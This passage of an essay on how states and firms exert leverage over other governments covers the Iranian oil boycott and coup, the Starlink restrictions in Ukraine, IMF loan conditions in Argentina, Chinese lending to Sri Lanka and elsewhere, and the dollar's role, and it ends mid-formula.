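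Britain considered seizing Abadan by force but dropped the idea when President Truman opposed it. The company then relied on a boycott. It threatened to sue anyone who bought Iranian oil, and the other big oil companies, which owned most of the tankers and had plenty of crude in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, joined the boycott. Iran's output fell from about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950 to about 20,000 in 1952.

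Anglo-Iranian badly damaged Iran's income, yet Mossadegh held out for more than two years, until a coup organised by the CIA and British intelligence removed him in August 1953. Even then the company did not get its monopoly back, and it gave up more than half of its business in Iran in return for American help. Under a settlement in 1954, it received 40 per cent of a new consortium and American companies received another 40 per cent, while Iran kept legal ownership of the oil.

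### What investors knew

In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu examined whether such operations were worth money to the companies concerned. They studied firms that had lost property to governments the United States later tried to overthrow, and used declassified documents to date the secret meetings where American officials approved each plot. For each firm they measured the abnormal return, meaning the rise in its share price beyond what the market's movement would predict.

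For a company that had lost all its property, the average abnormal return was 9 per cent in the four days after a secret approval, before the public knew anything, and more than 13 per cent after sixteen days. More of the total gain came from the approvals than from the coups themselves. The failed plan to invade Cuba had no such effect, perhaps because newspapers had already reported it.

Somebody was evidently trading on leaked information, according to Slate's account of the study. The sample contains only a handful of coups, but the timing is hard to explain by chance. The prices show that investors thought a decision in Washington could restore property the companies had been unable to recover themselves, but they don't show whether the companies caused the coups or merely expected to profit from them.

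### How governments took the oil

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" to describe why foreign companies tend to lose their hold on host governments. Suppose an oilfield would cost $100 million to develop, sell $30 million of oil a year and cost $5 million a year to run. If the company insists on a return of $15 million a year, the government can tax it at most $10 million a year, or the company will not invest. But once the wells are built, the company would rather earn something than abandon them, so the government can raise the tax to almost $25 million.

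Occidental Petroleum, an American company, got most of its foreign oil from Libya. In 1970 Libya's new ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, exploited this dependence by ordering the company to cut production sharply. Occidental asked the much larger Exxon for cheap replacement supplies, but Exxon refused its terms. Occidental then accepted a higher price and a higher tax, and the other companies in Libya soon did the same.

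Governments then took over oil companies outright. Algeria took control of French oil companies in 1971, Iraq nationalised its main producer in 1972, and Kuwait and Venezuela had taken over their industries by 1976. Saudi Arabia bought out the last American shares in Aramco by 1980. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted 511 such takeovers across all industries by 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976.

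Mossadegh had tried the same thing and failed, mainly because buyers in 1951 could replace Iran's oil within months. By 1973 the world had almost no spare capacity, and independent refiners would buy from anyone. The oil-producing governments had also trained their own engineers. The United States and Britain did not send troops. Britain had just withdrawn its forces from the Gulf, and the Americans were leaving Vietnam. The companies kept making money by transporting and selling oil they no longer owned, which gave them less reason to demand intervention.

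### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine could not seize the satellites the way a government can seize an oil well, because they are not within its borders. Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, contrasts relying on Starlink with buying a tank or a shell. An army can own a Starlink terminal, but SpaceX decides where and how well it works.

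During a Ukrainian counter-offensive in September 2022, Musk told an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, according to three people cited in Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service* (2025). Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) reports that surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to aim. Ukraine still recaptured the city of Kherson that November. In the summer of 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy was asking President Trump to help persuade Musk to let Starlink guide strikes inside Russia, according to Fortune (2026).

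In mid-October 2026, Ukrainian terminals for Starlink and its military version, Starshield, began without warning to lose their connection when they moved faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reported that troops had to cancel missions. Service returned to normal on 24 October, but by 12 November, while American negotiators were meeting the Russians, Ukraine was again reporting the limit on Starshield. SpaceX denied that anything had changed. The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* quoted Zelenskyy as saying on 24 November that the restrictions were still in force.

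It remains unclear who ordered the limits on Starshield. In KSL's *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction*, Musk said that SpaceX had slowed Starlink because Ukraine was using a civilian service for lethal strikes, but that the American government controlled Starshield. Trump denied making the decision. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cited sources who attributed the order to the White House, though not necessarily to Trump. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had given the order, according to *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (Altman, 2026). If Musk acted alone, a businessman was limiting how a country at war could defend itself. If the White House was behind it, a state was using SpaceX as a hub, much as the United States used SWIFT. The 2022 shut-off is therefore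 better evidence of private power, since nobody has traced that order to Washington.

*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that the limits left Ukraine's interceptor drones unable to catch Russia's new jet-powered drones, and that Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 of these in November, twelve times as many as in August. Such harm does not by itself amount to control over Ukraine's decisions. Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries, but it resumed the attacks on 15 October, within days of the first restrictions. Some Ukrainian officials suspected that the November limits were meant to make them give up territory, but nobody has shown that Ukraine conceded anything because of them.

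Ukraine and its allies are looking for substitutes but will not have a good one soon. Averre reports that OneWeb, the only large European network, has more than 600 satellites, but its terminals are heavy and cost up to $10,000. The European Union does not expect to launch the first satellites of its own system until 2029. Ukraine put its first communications satellite into orbit in October 2026, on a SpaceX rocket.

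SpaceX needs no army to withhold its service, which would have been a weak threat coming from United Fruit or the East India Company. It is more exposed to its own government, which licenses its launches and radio frequencies and is one of its largest customers. The government has similar holds over AI companies. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire the capsule that carried American astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported, however, that when officials reviewed the contracts, they concluded that the government could not do without most of them.

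## Whether IMF loan conditions are obeyed

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends in instalments and can withhold the next one if a government breaks its promises. These promises, known as conditionality, cover matters that governments usually decide for themselves, such as pensions and fuel prices. The Fund has no soldiers and, unlike the foreigners who ran Ottoman and Chinese revenue offices, does not collect its borrowers' taxes. In October 2025, 86 countries owed it money, according to Ommey Nahida of the charity Christian Aid. If they all kept their promises, the Fund would control economic policy in much of the world at little cost, since borrowers normally repay with interest.

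### From request to waiver

A government short of foreign currency asks the IMF for a loan, negotiates a programme with IMF staff, and sets out its promises in a letter of intent. The IMF's Executive Board, which represents the member countries, then votes on the loan. If the board approves it, the government gets a first instalment and must pass a review, often every six months, to get each later one.

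| Type of condition | Example | If the government misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior action | Clearing unpaid foreign debts | The Board does not vote on the loan or review |
| Performance criterion | A minimum level of foreign reserves | The Board must grant a waiver before it pays |
| Indicative target | A minimum level of social spending | No waiver needed |
| Structural benchmark | Sending a pension bill to parliament | No waiver needed |

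Under the IMF's rules, the Board may waive a missed performance criterion if it believes the programme will still succeed, for example because the miss was minor or the government is correcting it. Some structural reforms were also performance criteria until the Fund abolished that category in 2009, as the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2018) notes. A government that fails to carry out a promised reform no longer needs a waiver.

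### Argentina misses its target

In April 2025 the IMF's Board approved a four-year, $20 billion loan to Argentina, the country's 23rd deal with the Fund according to Reuters' *Argentina reaches IMF staff deal* (2026). President Javier Milei's government received $12 billion at once. One of the loan's performance criteria set a minimum for net reserves, roughly the foreign currency the central bank holds minus what it has borrowed.

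On the first test date, 13 June 2025, Argentina's net reserves were minus $4.7 billion, below the required minimum of minus $1.1 billion. The IMF's *First Review Under the Extended Arrangement Under the Extended Fund Facility* (2025) attributes the shortfall partly to money that left the country before the programme began. The government was also prioritising lower inflation, and buying more dollars would have weakened the peso and made imports more expensive.

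By July the government had raised some dollars through bond sales and purchases, and IMF staff accepted this as corrective action. The Board granted a waiver, paid out $2 billion and agreed to let reserves recover more slowly.

| Expected net reserves, in billions of dollars | April 2025 plan | July 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 2.4 | −2.6 |
| June 2026 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| End of 2026 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
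| End of 2027 | 22.9 | 22.9 |

The goal for 2027 stayed the same, so Argentina now had to add $25.5 billion in the last two years instead of $20.5 billion. The economy minister, Luis Caputo, said, "With the IMF we have no problem," according to bne IntelliNews' *IMF clears path for $2bn Argentina disbursement despite reserve concerns* (2025).

At the end of 2025 Argentina missed even the lowered minimum by about $10 billion, after residents rushed to buy dollars before the October elections. In May 2026 the Board granted a second waiver, lowered the next target and paid out about $1 billion. By then the central bank had bought about $7.5 billion since January under a new programme of daily purchases, according to the IMF's *Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026).

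The next problem was the budget. In September 2026 the government said it had more than met its reserve target but might need a waiver for another key target, according to Perfil's *El Gobierno no descarta pedir un waiver por el incumplimiento* (2026). Morales's *The IMF Third Review of Argentina Will Test a Fiscal Target* (2026) reports that the Fund had already lowered that year's goal for the primary surplus (revenue minus non-interest spending) from 2.2 to 1.4 per cent of national output. The Board is due to decide on a further $900 million in mid-December, according to La Capital's *El FMI se reunirá a mediados de diciembre para habilitar el desembolso* (2026).

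### Who wants the conditions

Many critics think the Fund's largest shareholders use it to set policy for weak states. A country's votes depend mainly on how much it contributes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, enough to block changes to the Fund's rules that need an 85 per cent majority. It has no formal veto over loans, but the Board seldom approves one against American wishes.

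The Fund's demands are extensive. Alexander Kentikelenis, Thomas Stubbs and Lawrence King (2016) went through its loan documents from 1985 to 2014 and counted 55,465 conditions in 131 countries. They found that structural conditions became more common again after 2008, although the Fund said it had cut back. Their count does not measure how many of these conditions borrowers met.

The political scientist James Vreeland argued in *The IMF and Economic Development* (2003) that some governments want conditions because the conditions help them defeat opponents at home. Uruguay signed an IMF agreement in 1990 although it had ample reserves. Its new president, Luis Alberto Lacalle, wanted to cut the deficit but faced resistance in the legislature. Suppose legislators would lose 3 units of support by passing a reform and nothing by rejecting it, so they reject it. If rejection would also lose the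 country an IMF loan worth 2 units and damage its credit by another 2, they do better to accept.

In such a case the Fund's loan puts pressure on the legislature but not on the president. Like Robinson's collaborating elites, the president uses foreign backing for his own ends. Other governments sign because they need the money and then do not comply with the conditions.

Argentina's record fits both accounts better than it fits outside control. Milei had promised a balanced budget before he took office. His government met every quantitative performance criterion in early 2024, under the previous loan (IMF 2024), and met its fiscal targets for 2025. In 2025 it missed the Fund's target for reserves, which conflicted with Milei's own fight against inflation. The daily dollar purchases are the best evidence of influence, because IMF staff urged a regular schedule in July 2025 and the central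 bank adopted one the following January. But investors also wanted larger reserves, and the government had just been through a currency crisis.

### Who gets leniency

If large shareholders control the IMF, their allies should get easier loan terms. Dreher and Jensen (2007) studied 206 letters of intent from 38 countries and found fewer conditions for governments that voted with the United States at the United Nations. But those governments might have received fewer conditions because their policies were already better.

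Temporary seats on the UN Security Council provide a better test because they rotate, so a country's economic condition is unlikely to explain when it gets one. Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Vreeland (2015) compared 314 programmes in 101 countries between 1992 and 2008 and found that countries on the Council received about 30 per cent fewer conditions. Those conditions could still be harsh, but the difference in number is hard to explain without politics.

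In a 2004 article, the political scientist Randall Stone tracked IMF programmes month by month in 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. The Fund often suspended loans, but it enforced its conditions less strictly on countries with influence in Washington, Paris or London. He measured that influence by American aid, UN votes and membership of post-colonial organisations. He concluded that the Fund's threats lacked credibility because its main shareholders stepped in to protect their clients. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a review from Boston University, likewise finds that countries aligned with Western shareholders are more likely to get loans, and on easier terms.

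The Fund's shareholders use their power to excuse allied governments from loan conditions, presumably in return for cooperation on other matters. This makes the Fund a poor instrument for controlling those allies' economic policy.

The United States also lent directly to Argentina. In October 2025, weeks before the elections, the Treasury offered a swap line through which Argentina could exchange pesos for up to $20 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned no economic conditions. He defended Argentina's limits on the peso's exchange rate, despite speculation that he would press for a free float. President Trump did set a political condition before the vote, which Milei's party won, by warning that he would not be generous if Milei lost.

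Argentina drew $2.5 billion and had repaid it by January (Fortune, 2026). It repaid the money by borrowing the same amount from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, according to a footnote in the IMF staff report. For a few months, the United States, the Fund's largest shareholder, had given Argentina a way to put off doing what the Fund asked.

Friendship with Washington cannot be the whole explanation, because the previous, left-leaning government got waivers too. The IMF's *Fifth and Sixth Reviews under the Extended Arrangement* (2023) blames missed targets on both a historic drought and the government's own policies, but the Board still paid. Argentina owes the Fund more than $57 billion, or 34.5 per cent of the Fund's outstanding loans, according to MercoPress' *IMF approves second review of Argentina program, unlocking US$1 billion disbursement* (2026).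 A default on that scale would hurt the Fund badly, so it has its own reasons to keep the programme going. The United States had lost leverage over South Vietnam in much the same way.

In December 2001 the Fund withheld more than $1.2 billion from Argentina because the government had missed its deficit target. Within three weeks the president resigned and Argentina announced a default on its debt to private creditors. In January 2006 President Néstor Kirchner repaid the remaining $9.5 billion Argentina owed the Fund early to end its supervision. Repayment was popular at home, but a government has little reason to give up that much of its reserves to escape conditions it can safely ignore. In 2018 Argentina returned for what became the largest loan in the Fund's history.

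### Why compliance is hard to measure

Early researchers measured compliance by how much of a loan the Fund paid out. Tony Killick published figures of this kind in 1995, as did Michael Mussa and Miguel Savastano of the IMF in 1999. In a 2003 study, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, also at the IMF, counted programmes that broke down permanently.

| Study | Programmes approved | Measure of failure | Share that failed |
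|---|---|---|---|
| Killick | 1979–93 | Over a fifth of the loan unpaid | Just over half |
| Mussa and Savastano | 1973–97 | Over half of the loan unpaid | More than a third |
| Ivanova and colleagues | 1992–98 | Permanent interruption | About 44% |

Loan payments are an unreliable guide to whether governments meet IMF conditions. A government may stop drawing on a loan because its crisis is over. Another may miss conditions and still draw the full amount because the IMF grants waivers. By May 2026, Argentina had received three-quarters of its loan despite missing the reserve target at both reviews. Interruptions to loans may also have become rarer without compliance improving. An IMF review in 2005 found fewer permanent interruptions but no fall in temporary ones, and reported that the Fund was still using waivers to give governments more flexibility after they missed conditions.

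The Fund's public database, MONA, records what happened to each loan condition. But it relies on reviews, so conditions may go unrecorded when a programme collapses before its next review, which makes compliance look better than it was. A government can also meet a target because the Fund lowered it first.

Borrowers are also not a random sample of governments. Suppose 50 governments favour reform and 80 per cent of them will cut their deficits, while another 50 oppose it and 20 per cent of them will. If 40 of the reformers and 10 of the opponents borrow from the Fund, 34 of the 50 borrowers will cut their deficits, compared with 16 of the 50 others, even if the loans change nothing. The bias can run the other way, because countries in the deepest trouble are the most likely to borrow and to fail to cut their deficits.

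Researchers try to correct for this by estimating which countries would have borrowed anyway. Dreher did so in a 2006 study of 98 countries between 1970 and 2000, and found that programmes reduced growth and that complying with the conditions made up for only a small part of the loss. His 2009 survey of the research found little evidence that conditionality worked. Such corrections require a factor that affects borrowing but does not otherwise affect growth, and one is difficult to find.

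Researchers disagree about why governments fail to comply. Ivanova and colleagues found that domestic politics mattered most, especially powerful interest groups and divided governments, while the number of conditions made no clear difference. Bernhard Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, using newer data covering more years, found that programmes with more structural conditions were more likely to break down. The two findings are compatible if long lists of reforms raise the risk of breakdown most where a government is already weak.

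The IMF's last completed review of its loan conditions, the *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019), covered programmes from September 2011 to the end of 2017. The Fund judged about three-quarters of them at least partly successful, but it was assessing its own programmes, and a programme can succeed without full compliance. In March and April, the IMF (2026) took public comments on its next review, the first since the pandemic. At a session in Washington that April, researchers questioned whether the Fund was learning from its record, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *The IMF Review of Conditionality* (2026).

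### What the loans buy

IMF loans seem to produce lasting reform less reliably than measures a government can finish before the next review. The Fund's independent evaluators reported in 2007 that governments had met only about half of the structural conditions from 1995 to 2004 on time. Most of the conditions would have brought little lasting change even if met, and compliance was only weakly related to later progress on reform.

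In a 2019 article, Stephanie Rickard and Teri Caraway found a similar pattern in public-sector pay. Conditions aimed at the public sector reduced governments' wage bills in the short run but showed little sign of a lasting effect. In Pakistan, governments have raised electricity and gas prices at the Fund's insistence. Dawn's *The lender that governs* complains that the power sector's chain of unpaid bills remains, and blames theft, inefficiency and ruinous contracts with private power producers, which higher prices cannot fix.

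A government that raises a price only because the Fund requires it is obeying, and a country that borrows repeatedly may have to obey repeatedly. The Fund therefore has real control over some governments' budgets while they need its money and have no other lender. Chinese rescue loans have given some governments an alternative. The Fund's approval also matters to private lenders, and Reinsberg and colleagues found that capital markets reacted badly when a programme broke down. Much the same pressure made Argentina settle with its creditors in the 1890s.

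Argentina's latest structural benchmarks show how little a government can do and still formally comply with IMF conditions. The IMF staff report lists six that the government completed by the end of 2025. Four called for plans, reports or guidelines, and the other two for better information systems. Congress also passed a far-reaching labour law, but Milei had wanted one anyway. Pension reform, which is more likely to lose a government votes, has been slower. The Fund first expected a proposal by December 2026, then moved the deadline to December 2027, which is after the next presidential election.

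## Whether Chinese lending traps borrowers

A government that dislikes the IMF's conditions can sometimes borrow from China, whose state banks ask for few changes in economic policy. Critics accuse China of "debt-trap diplomacy", which means lending money it knows a borrower cannot repay so that it can take assets or political concessions when the borrower defaults.

Brahma Chellaney, an Indian strategist, accused China of trapping borrowers in debt in *China's debt-trap diplomacy* (2017), a column in The Strategist about the Belt and Road Initiative. China had launched this programme of ports, railways and power stations abroad in 2013. Chellaney thought it was "even better for China that the projects don't do well", because heavier debts gave China more leverage. American officials soon took up the idea. Rex Tillerson, then secretary of state, spoke of "predatory economics" in October 2017,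 and a year later Vice-President Mike Pence warned of a Chinese "forward military base" in Sri Lanka. Brautigam (2020) reports in *A critical look at Chinese 'debt-trap diplomacy'* that within 12 months of the column, a Google search for the phrase "debt-trap diplomacy" returned nearly 2 million results.

The accusation that Chinese lending traps borrowers combines a claim about China's intentions with two claims about results: that debt gives China power over borrowers, and that China gains when projects fail. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

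### The port at Hambantota

Pence was talking about Hambantota, on Sri Lanka's south coast. *Debunking the Myth of ‘Debt-trap Diplomacy’* (Jones and Hameiri, 2020) says that Sri Lankan politicians had wanted a deepwater harbour there since the 1970s. Hambantota was the home district of Mahinda Rajapaksa, who became president in 2005. In 2007 his government looked for foreign money to build the harbour, apparently approaching India too, but only China agreed. China Harbour, a Chinese state-owned builder, had lobbied hard for the project.

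Danish consultants had advised Sri Lanka to start with bulk cargo and expand once the port was earning money. Rajapaksa began a second, larger phase straight away. In 2016 the port took in $11.8 million and cost $10 million to operate, while payments on its Chinese loans came to about $58 million.

Moramudali and Panduwawala (2022) calculate in *Evolution of Chinese Lending to Sri Lanka Since the mid-2000s* that this was only 3.2 per cent of Sri Lanka's external debt payments that year. China's share of the country's total foreign debt was larger, but estimates depend on what they include.

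| Foreign debt included | China's share |
|---|---|
| Central government only, 2016 | 9% |
| Central government and state companies, end of 2021 | 19.6% |
| Debt on which Sri Lanka stopped paying in April 2022 | About 26% |

The first figure comes from Jones and Hameiri, the second from Moramudali and Panduwawala, and the third from the Daily Mirror. Even by the highest of these figures, Sri Lanka owed most of its debt to lenders other than China. It had borrowed heavily by selling bonds, at interest rates averaging 6.9 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent on its Chinese loans.

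By 2016 Sri Lanka was short of dollars and had turned to the IMF, which wanted it to reduce the losses of state companies, including the ports authority. The government tried to lease Hambantota port to Japanese and Indian firms before reaching a deal with China Merchants Port, a Chinese state-owned company. Under the 2017 agreement, China Merchants paid $974 million for 85 per cent of a company that holds a 99-year lease on the port, which the ports authority still owns.

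China did not cancel any debt in exchange for the port lease. The money went into Sri Lanka's foreign reserves, and the government spent it in 2018 and 2019 on general needs, including payments to other creditors. Ranil Wickremesinghe, the prime minister who made the deal, later explained that paying off the cheap port loans would have meant borrowing the same amount again at commercial rates. Moramudali and Panduwawala also found that none of the loan agreements made the port collateral. Sri Lanka sold the lease to get through a debt crisis, much as Argentina sold its state railways in the 1890s, but most of the pressure on Sri Lanka came from bond payments and the IMF.

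Hambantota has not become a Chinese naval base. Chinese submarines visited Sri Lanka in 2014, but they docked in Colombo, three years before the lease. An episode in August 2022 looks more like a concession. Sri Lanka had defaulted four months earlier and needed China's agreement to restructure its debts. The government asked China to postpone a visit to Hambantota by the *Yuan Wang 5*, a satellite-tracking ship linked to the Chinese armed forces, then let it dock despite Indian objections. But in January 2024, with the debt talks still unfinished, Sri Lanka banned foreign research ships for a year, which mainly affected China.

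### Whether China meant borrowers to fail

Jones and Hameiri argue that China's lending system is too fragmented to carry out a plan to trap borrowers. The borrowing government usually requests the project, often after a Chinese construction company has encouraged it to. The banks have few staff in the country to assess the project, and they may approve a poor one if the borrowing state guarantees repayment. They then pay the builder directly, so the builder makes money even if the project goes unused, while the bank bears the risk. At Hambantota in Sri Lanka, two Chinese state companies competed for the port contract, and each reportedly recruited a different brother of the president to argue its case.

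Deborah Brautigam, who has studied Chinese lending in Africa for decades, found no evidence of deliberate traps there, according to the China Global South Project's *Deborah Brautigam*. Boston University (2023) advised American officials to stop using the term "debt-trap diplomacy". China's new loans to developing countries fell from over $50 billion in 2016 to $18 billion in 2019, according to the Lowy Institute's *Peak repayment* (2025). This decline also counts against a deliberate plan, because China would have had little reason to cut lending as failed projects multiplied if it had profited from them.

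Some critics of China's lending accept much of this but think it is too easy on China. Carmody (2020), in *Dependence not debt-trap diplomacy*, agrees that the debt-trap accusation is largely unjustified but says African countries are becoming more dependent on China. *Chinese lending to Sri Lanka*, a reply to Moramudali and Panduwawala in the Daily FT, calls the Chinese loans "quasi-predatory" and the bonds "predatory".

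The most serious objection is that a lender can do harm through indifference. If a bank can collect from a country's oil exports, it has less reason to care whether the railway it paid for will ever make money. The borrower ends up with the same debt whether or not the lender meant to trap it. Intentions may also have changed. *Chasing China* (Parks, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that China now wants to be the lender that no government can risk antagonising. China could seek influence this way without borrowers going bankrupt.

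### What the contracts say

Chinese lenders rarely publish their contracts. *How China Lends*, by Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, compares 100 of them, covering 24 countries, with other lenders' contracts. Many of the Chinese contracts forbid the borrower to reveal the terms, and some forbid it to reveal that the loan exists. Many also contain cross-default clauses, under which a borrower that defaults on one loan may have to repay others early.

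Chinese lenders usually try to stay out of joint restructurings, in which creditors agree to share the losses. All five of the Hambantota agreements that Moramudali and Panduwawala obtained include a promise not to ask China for terms comparable to those of other creditors. They doubt that a court in any major financial centre would enforce this promise, but it could still complicate negotiations.

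Some clauses cover more than money. A Chinese bank can recall a loan if the borrower harms the interests of any Chinese entity, according to Diplomacy and Commerce's *What 100 contracts reveal about China’s development lending*. China Development Bank, one of the two main state lenders, could also demand repayment if the borrower broke off diplomatic relations with China. Anna Gelpern, a law professor who worked on the study, said in Devex's *How does China lend* that there was no single "smoking gun clause", but the clauses together gave Chinese lenders impressive bargaining power.

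Later research on collateral explains more of that power. Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues found in *How China Collateralizes* (2025) that Chinese state lenders had secured at least 46 per cent of their lending to public borrowers in developing countries between 2000 and 2021, or about $420 billion in 57 countries. The lenders seldom took ports or railways as security, since these are hard to sell. They preferred cash in escrow accounts, which restrict when the owner can withdraw money. Most of these accounts are in China.

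The money in the repayment accounts usually comes from a country's main export, such as Angola's oil or Ghana's cocoa, rather than from the project the loan paid for. A Chinese state company buys the oil and pays into the account, and the bank takes what it is owed before releasing the rest. In 14 mostly poor countries with detailed records, the account balances averaged more than a fifth of a year's payments on all foreign public debt.

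### How an account gives leverage

Suppose a government sells $500 million of oil a year through such an account. It owes the bank $1 billion, repays $100 million a year and must always leave $100 million in the account. In a normal year the bank takes its $100 million repayment and releases the other $400 million.

Then the price of oil halves, and the government thinks about skipping a payment so that it can import food. If it skips the payment, the bank can demand the whole loan back and keep whatever reaches the account. The government needs six months to find another buyer for its oil, and in that time another $125 million would reach the account. With the $100 million already there, the government would lose $225 million in cash by skipping a $100 million payment. That money would reduce its debt, but it needs the cash now. It does better to pay, or to ask for more time on terms that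 suit the bank, and in either case the bank has not seized anything. Bondholders have no such account, so they are more likely to go unpaid.

In 2024 Angola had to negotiate with China Development Bank before it could use $150 million to $200 million a month of oil money held in this way.

The Ottoman bondholders had similar control over revenue, but they needed staff inside the empire to collect taxes, and they got them only after the Ottomans had lost a war. Chinese banks need neither the staff nor a war, because governments agree to the revenue accounts to get the loans. When a government pays China first in a year when it would rather pay for food, the bank controls that revenue, though not the government's other policies. This kind of control also requires the borrower to have something to sell. Ghana financed roads against expected income from refined bauxite, but the income never came.

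A lender has leverage even without an account if the borrower cannot borrow elsewhere. In 2008, a year after signing the first Hambantota loan, China's Export-Import Bank asked for a higher interest rate. Sri Lanka's finance ministry agreed because "finding alternative financing for such a large project is not an option". The bank offered a choice between a fixed rate of 6.3 per cent and a floating one. The higher charge is evidence of the bank's power, but the ministry itself chose the fixed rate, just before world interest rates collapsed.

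### Rescue loans and political favours

China also lends to governments that are already in financial trouble. Sebastian Horn, Bradley Parks, Carmen Reinhart and Christoph Trebesch counted $240 billion of such rescue lending to 22 countries up to 2021. About $170 billion came from China's central bank through swap lines in Chinese currency. The other loans carried an average interest rate of about 5 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for a typical IMF rescue. A government may pay the difference to put off the IMF's conditions. Sri Lanka borrowed from China Development Bank from 2018 and did not seek a new IMF programme until it was close to default. In 2023 Argentina used its Chinese swap line to pay the IMF.

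Laos may be the best example of a country that gave up an asset under pressure from its debts. In 2020, when it was struggling to pay, it agreed to give a Chinese state company a majority stake in the firm that runs its high-voltage grid. But China has also let Laos postpone large payments.

The evidence that China pays for diplomatic support is stronger than the evidence that it extracts support from debtors. The Lowy Institute found that China announced new loans to Burkina Faso, the Dominican Republic, Solomon Islands, Nicaragua and Honduras within 18 months of each country's switching recognition from Taiwan to Beijing. The loans were often the first of their size, so old debts to China can hardly explain the switches. Honduras sold its recognition to China because China offered the better deal. Shortly before the switch, it had asked Taiwan for more than $2 billion, according to Taiwan's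 government.

In a 2018 article on Africa, Axel Dreher and colleagues found that China gave more aid to countries that voted with it at the United Nations, while its more commercial loans depended mainly on economic interests. Aid may change votes, or China may reward governments that already agree with it. Neither explanation would show that indebted governments vote as China tells them to.

### Who bears the losses

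Parks and colleagues put China's lending and grants at $2.2 trillion between 2000 and 2023, counting rich countries and private companies. The United States received the most, more than $200 billion, which is hard to explain as a debt trap. In 2023, 76 per cent of the money went to high-income and upper-middle-income countries.

AidData, a research laboratory at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, publishes the *Chinese PPG Loan Performance Dataset*. It covers a narrower group of loans, those that public bodies in developing countries took out or guaranteed. Its figures, updated in 2026, are far higher than the World Bank's, which rely on what borrowers report.

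| Billions of dollars | World Bank | AidData |
|---|---|---|
| Total loans promised | 331 | 804 |
| Debt outstanding, end of 2024 | 148 | 313 |
| Payments due in 2026 | 26 | 80 |

AidData includes loans that Chinese banks made through offshore affiliates and money drawn from central-bank swap lines. China has usually renewed the swaps, so borrowers may not have to repay all of this debt when it falls due.

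Since about 2019, developing countries have paid China more than they have received in new loans. AidData estimates the difference at $185.5 billion from 2020 to 2026. Repayments normally exceed new loans once a lending boom ends, so this does not mean the lending was profitable. The burden on poor countries is still heavy. The Lowy Institute expected the 75 poorest and most vulnerable countries to pay China $22 billion in 2025.

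China's banks have also had losses and delays. AidData found arrears, default or other signs of distress on loans worth $286.6 billion, more than a third of the total promised. In VoxDev's *The rise and fall of China's overseas lending* (2026), Horn calls China "an international subprime creditor" and compares its lending with earlier booms that ended in default, in the 1930s and the 1980s. Chinese banks have mostly responded as Western banks did in the 1980s, by giving borrowers another year or two without reducing the debt. This hides the banks' losses and keeps borrowers paying.

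According to the Lowy Institute, Beijing risks its friendships abroad if it presses too hard for repayment, but its own banks want their money back. Kenya's case shows how it may compromise. Many Kenyans feared that China would take the port of Mombasa if their government fell behind on its railway loans. Instead, Kenya announced in October 2025 that it had converted the loans from dollars into yuan. Early reports said this could save Kenya about $215 million a year. AidData's researchers concluded that the conversion was really a debt restructuring.

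## Whether using the dollar as a weapon weakens it

Kenya moved its railway loans into yuan to save money, but some governments have a stronger reason to avoid the dollar. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze almost half of Russia's foreign reserves. Any country that might quarrel with the United States could see that its reserves were at risk too. If enough of these countries stop using the dollar, the United States will lose one of its easiest ways to control other countries.

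### Why so much of the world uses dollars

People use a dominant currency largely because others already do. A Thai manufacturer that pays for Korean parts in dollars would rather sell in dollars too, so that its costs and income rise and fall together. Its bank then needs dollars to lend, and Thailand's central bank keeps some in reserve in case the banks run short. Each new user makes the currency easier to trade and more attractive to the next, which economists call a network effect.

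*The International Role of the U.S. Dollar* (Bertaut, von Beschwitz and Curcuru, 2025), a note from the US Federal Reserve, puts the dollar's share of trade invoices from 1999 to 2019 at 96 per cent in the Americas and 74 per cent in the Asia-Pacific region. Europe was the only region where another currency led.

Governments that save in a currency also need something safe to buy with it. *Features and Fragilities of the International Monetary System* (Prasad, 2026) compares the bond markets of the main issuers in late 2025.

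| Bonds outstanding, in trillions of dollars | Government | All |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 33.1 | 60.3 |
| Euro area | 14.5 | 27.9 |
| China | 13.4 | 27.9 |
| Japan | 8.5 | 11.4 |
| Britain | 3.6 | 6.8 |

The euro area's government debt market is less useful than its size suggests, because it is split among some twenty governments, and some of their debts are safer than others. The Federal Reserve also lends dollars to certain foreign central banks in a crisis. These loans reached $585 billion in 2008–09 and $450 billion in 2020, while banks made little use of similar arrangements in other currencies.

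### What the privilege is worth

MUFG's *Exorbitant Privilege* (2025) traces that phrase to Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the French finance minister in the 1960s. It refers to the advantages the United States draws from issuing the currency that others save and trade in. Economists often measure the privilege by comparing what the country earns abroad with what it pays to foreigners. If it owns assets *A* that return *a* per cent and has liabilities *L* that cost *l* per cent, its net gain is

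*aA* − *lL*,

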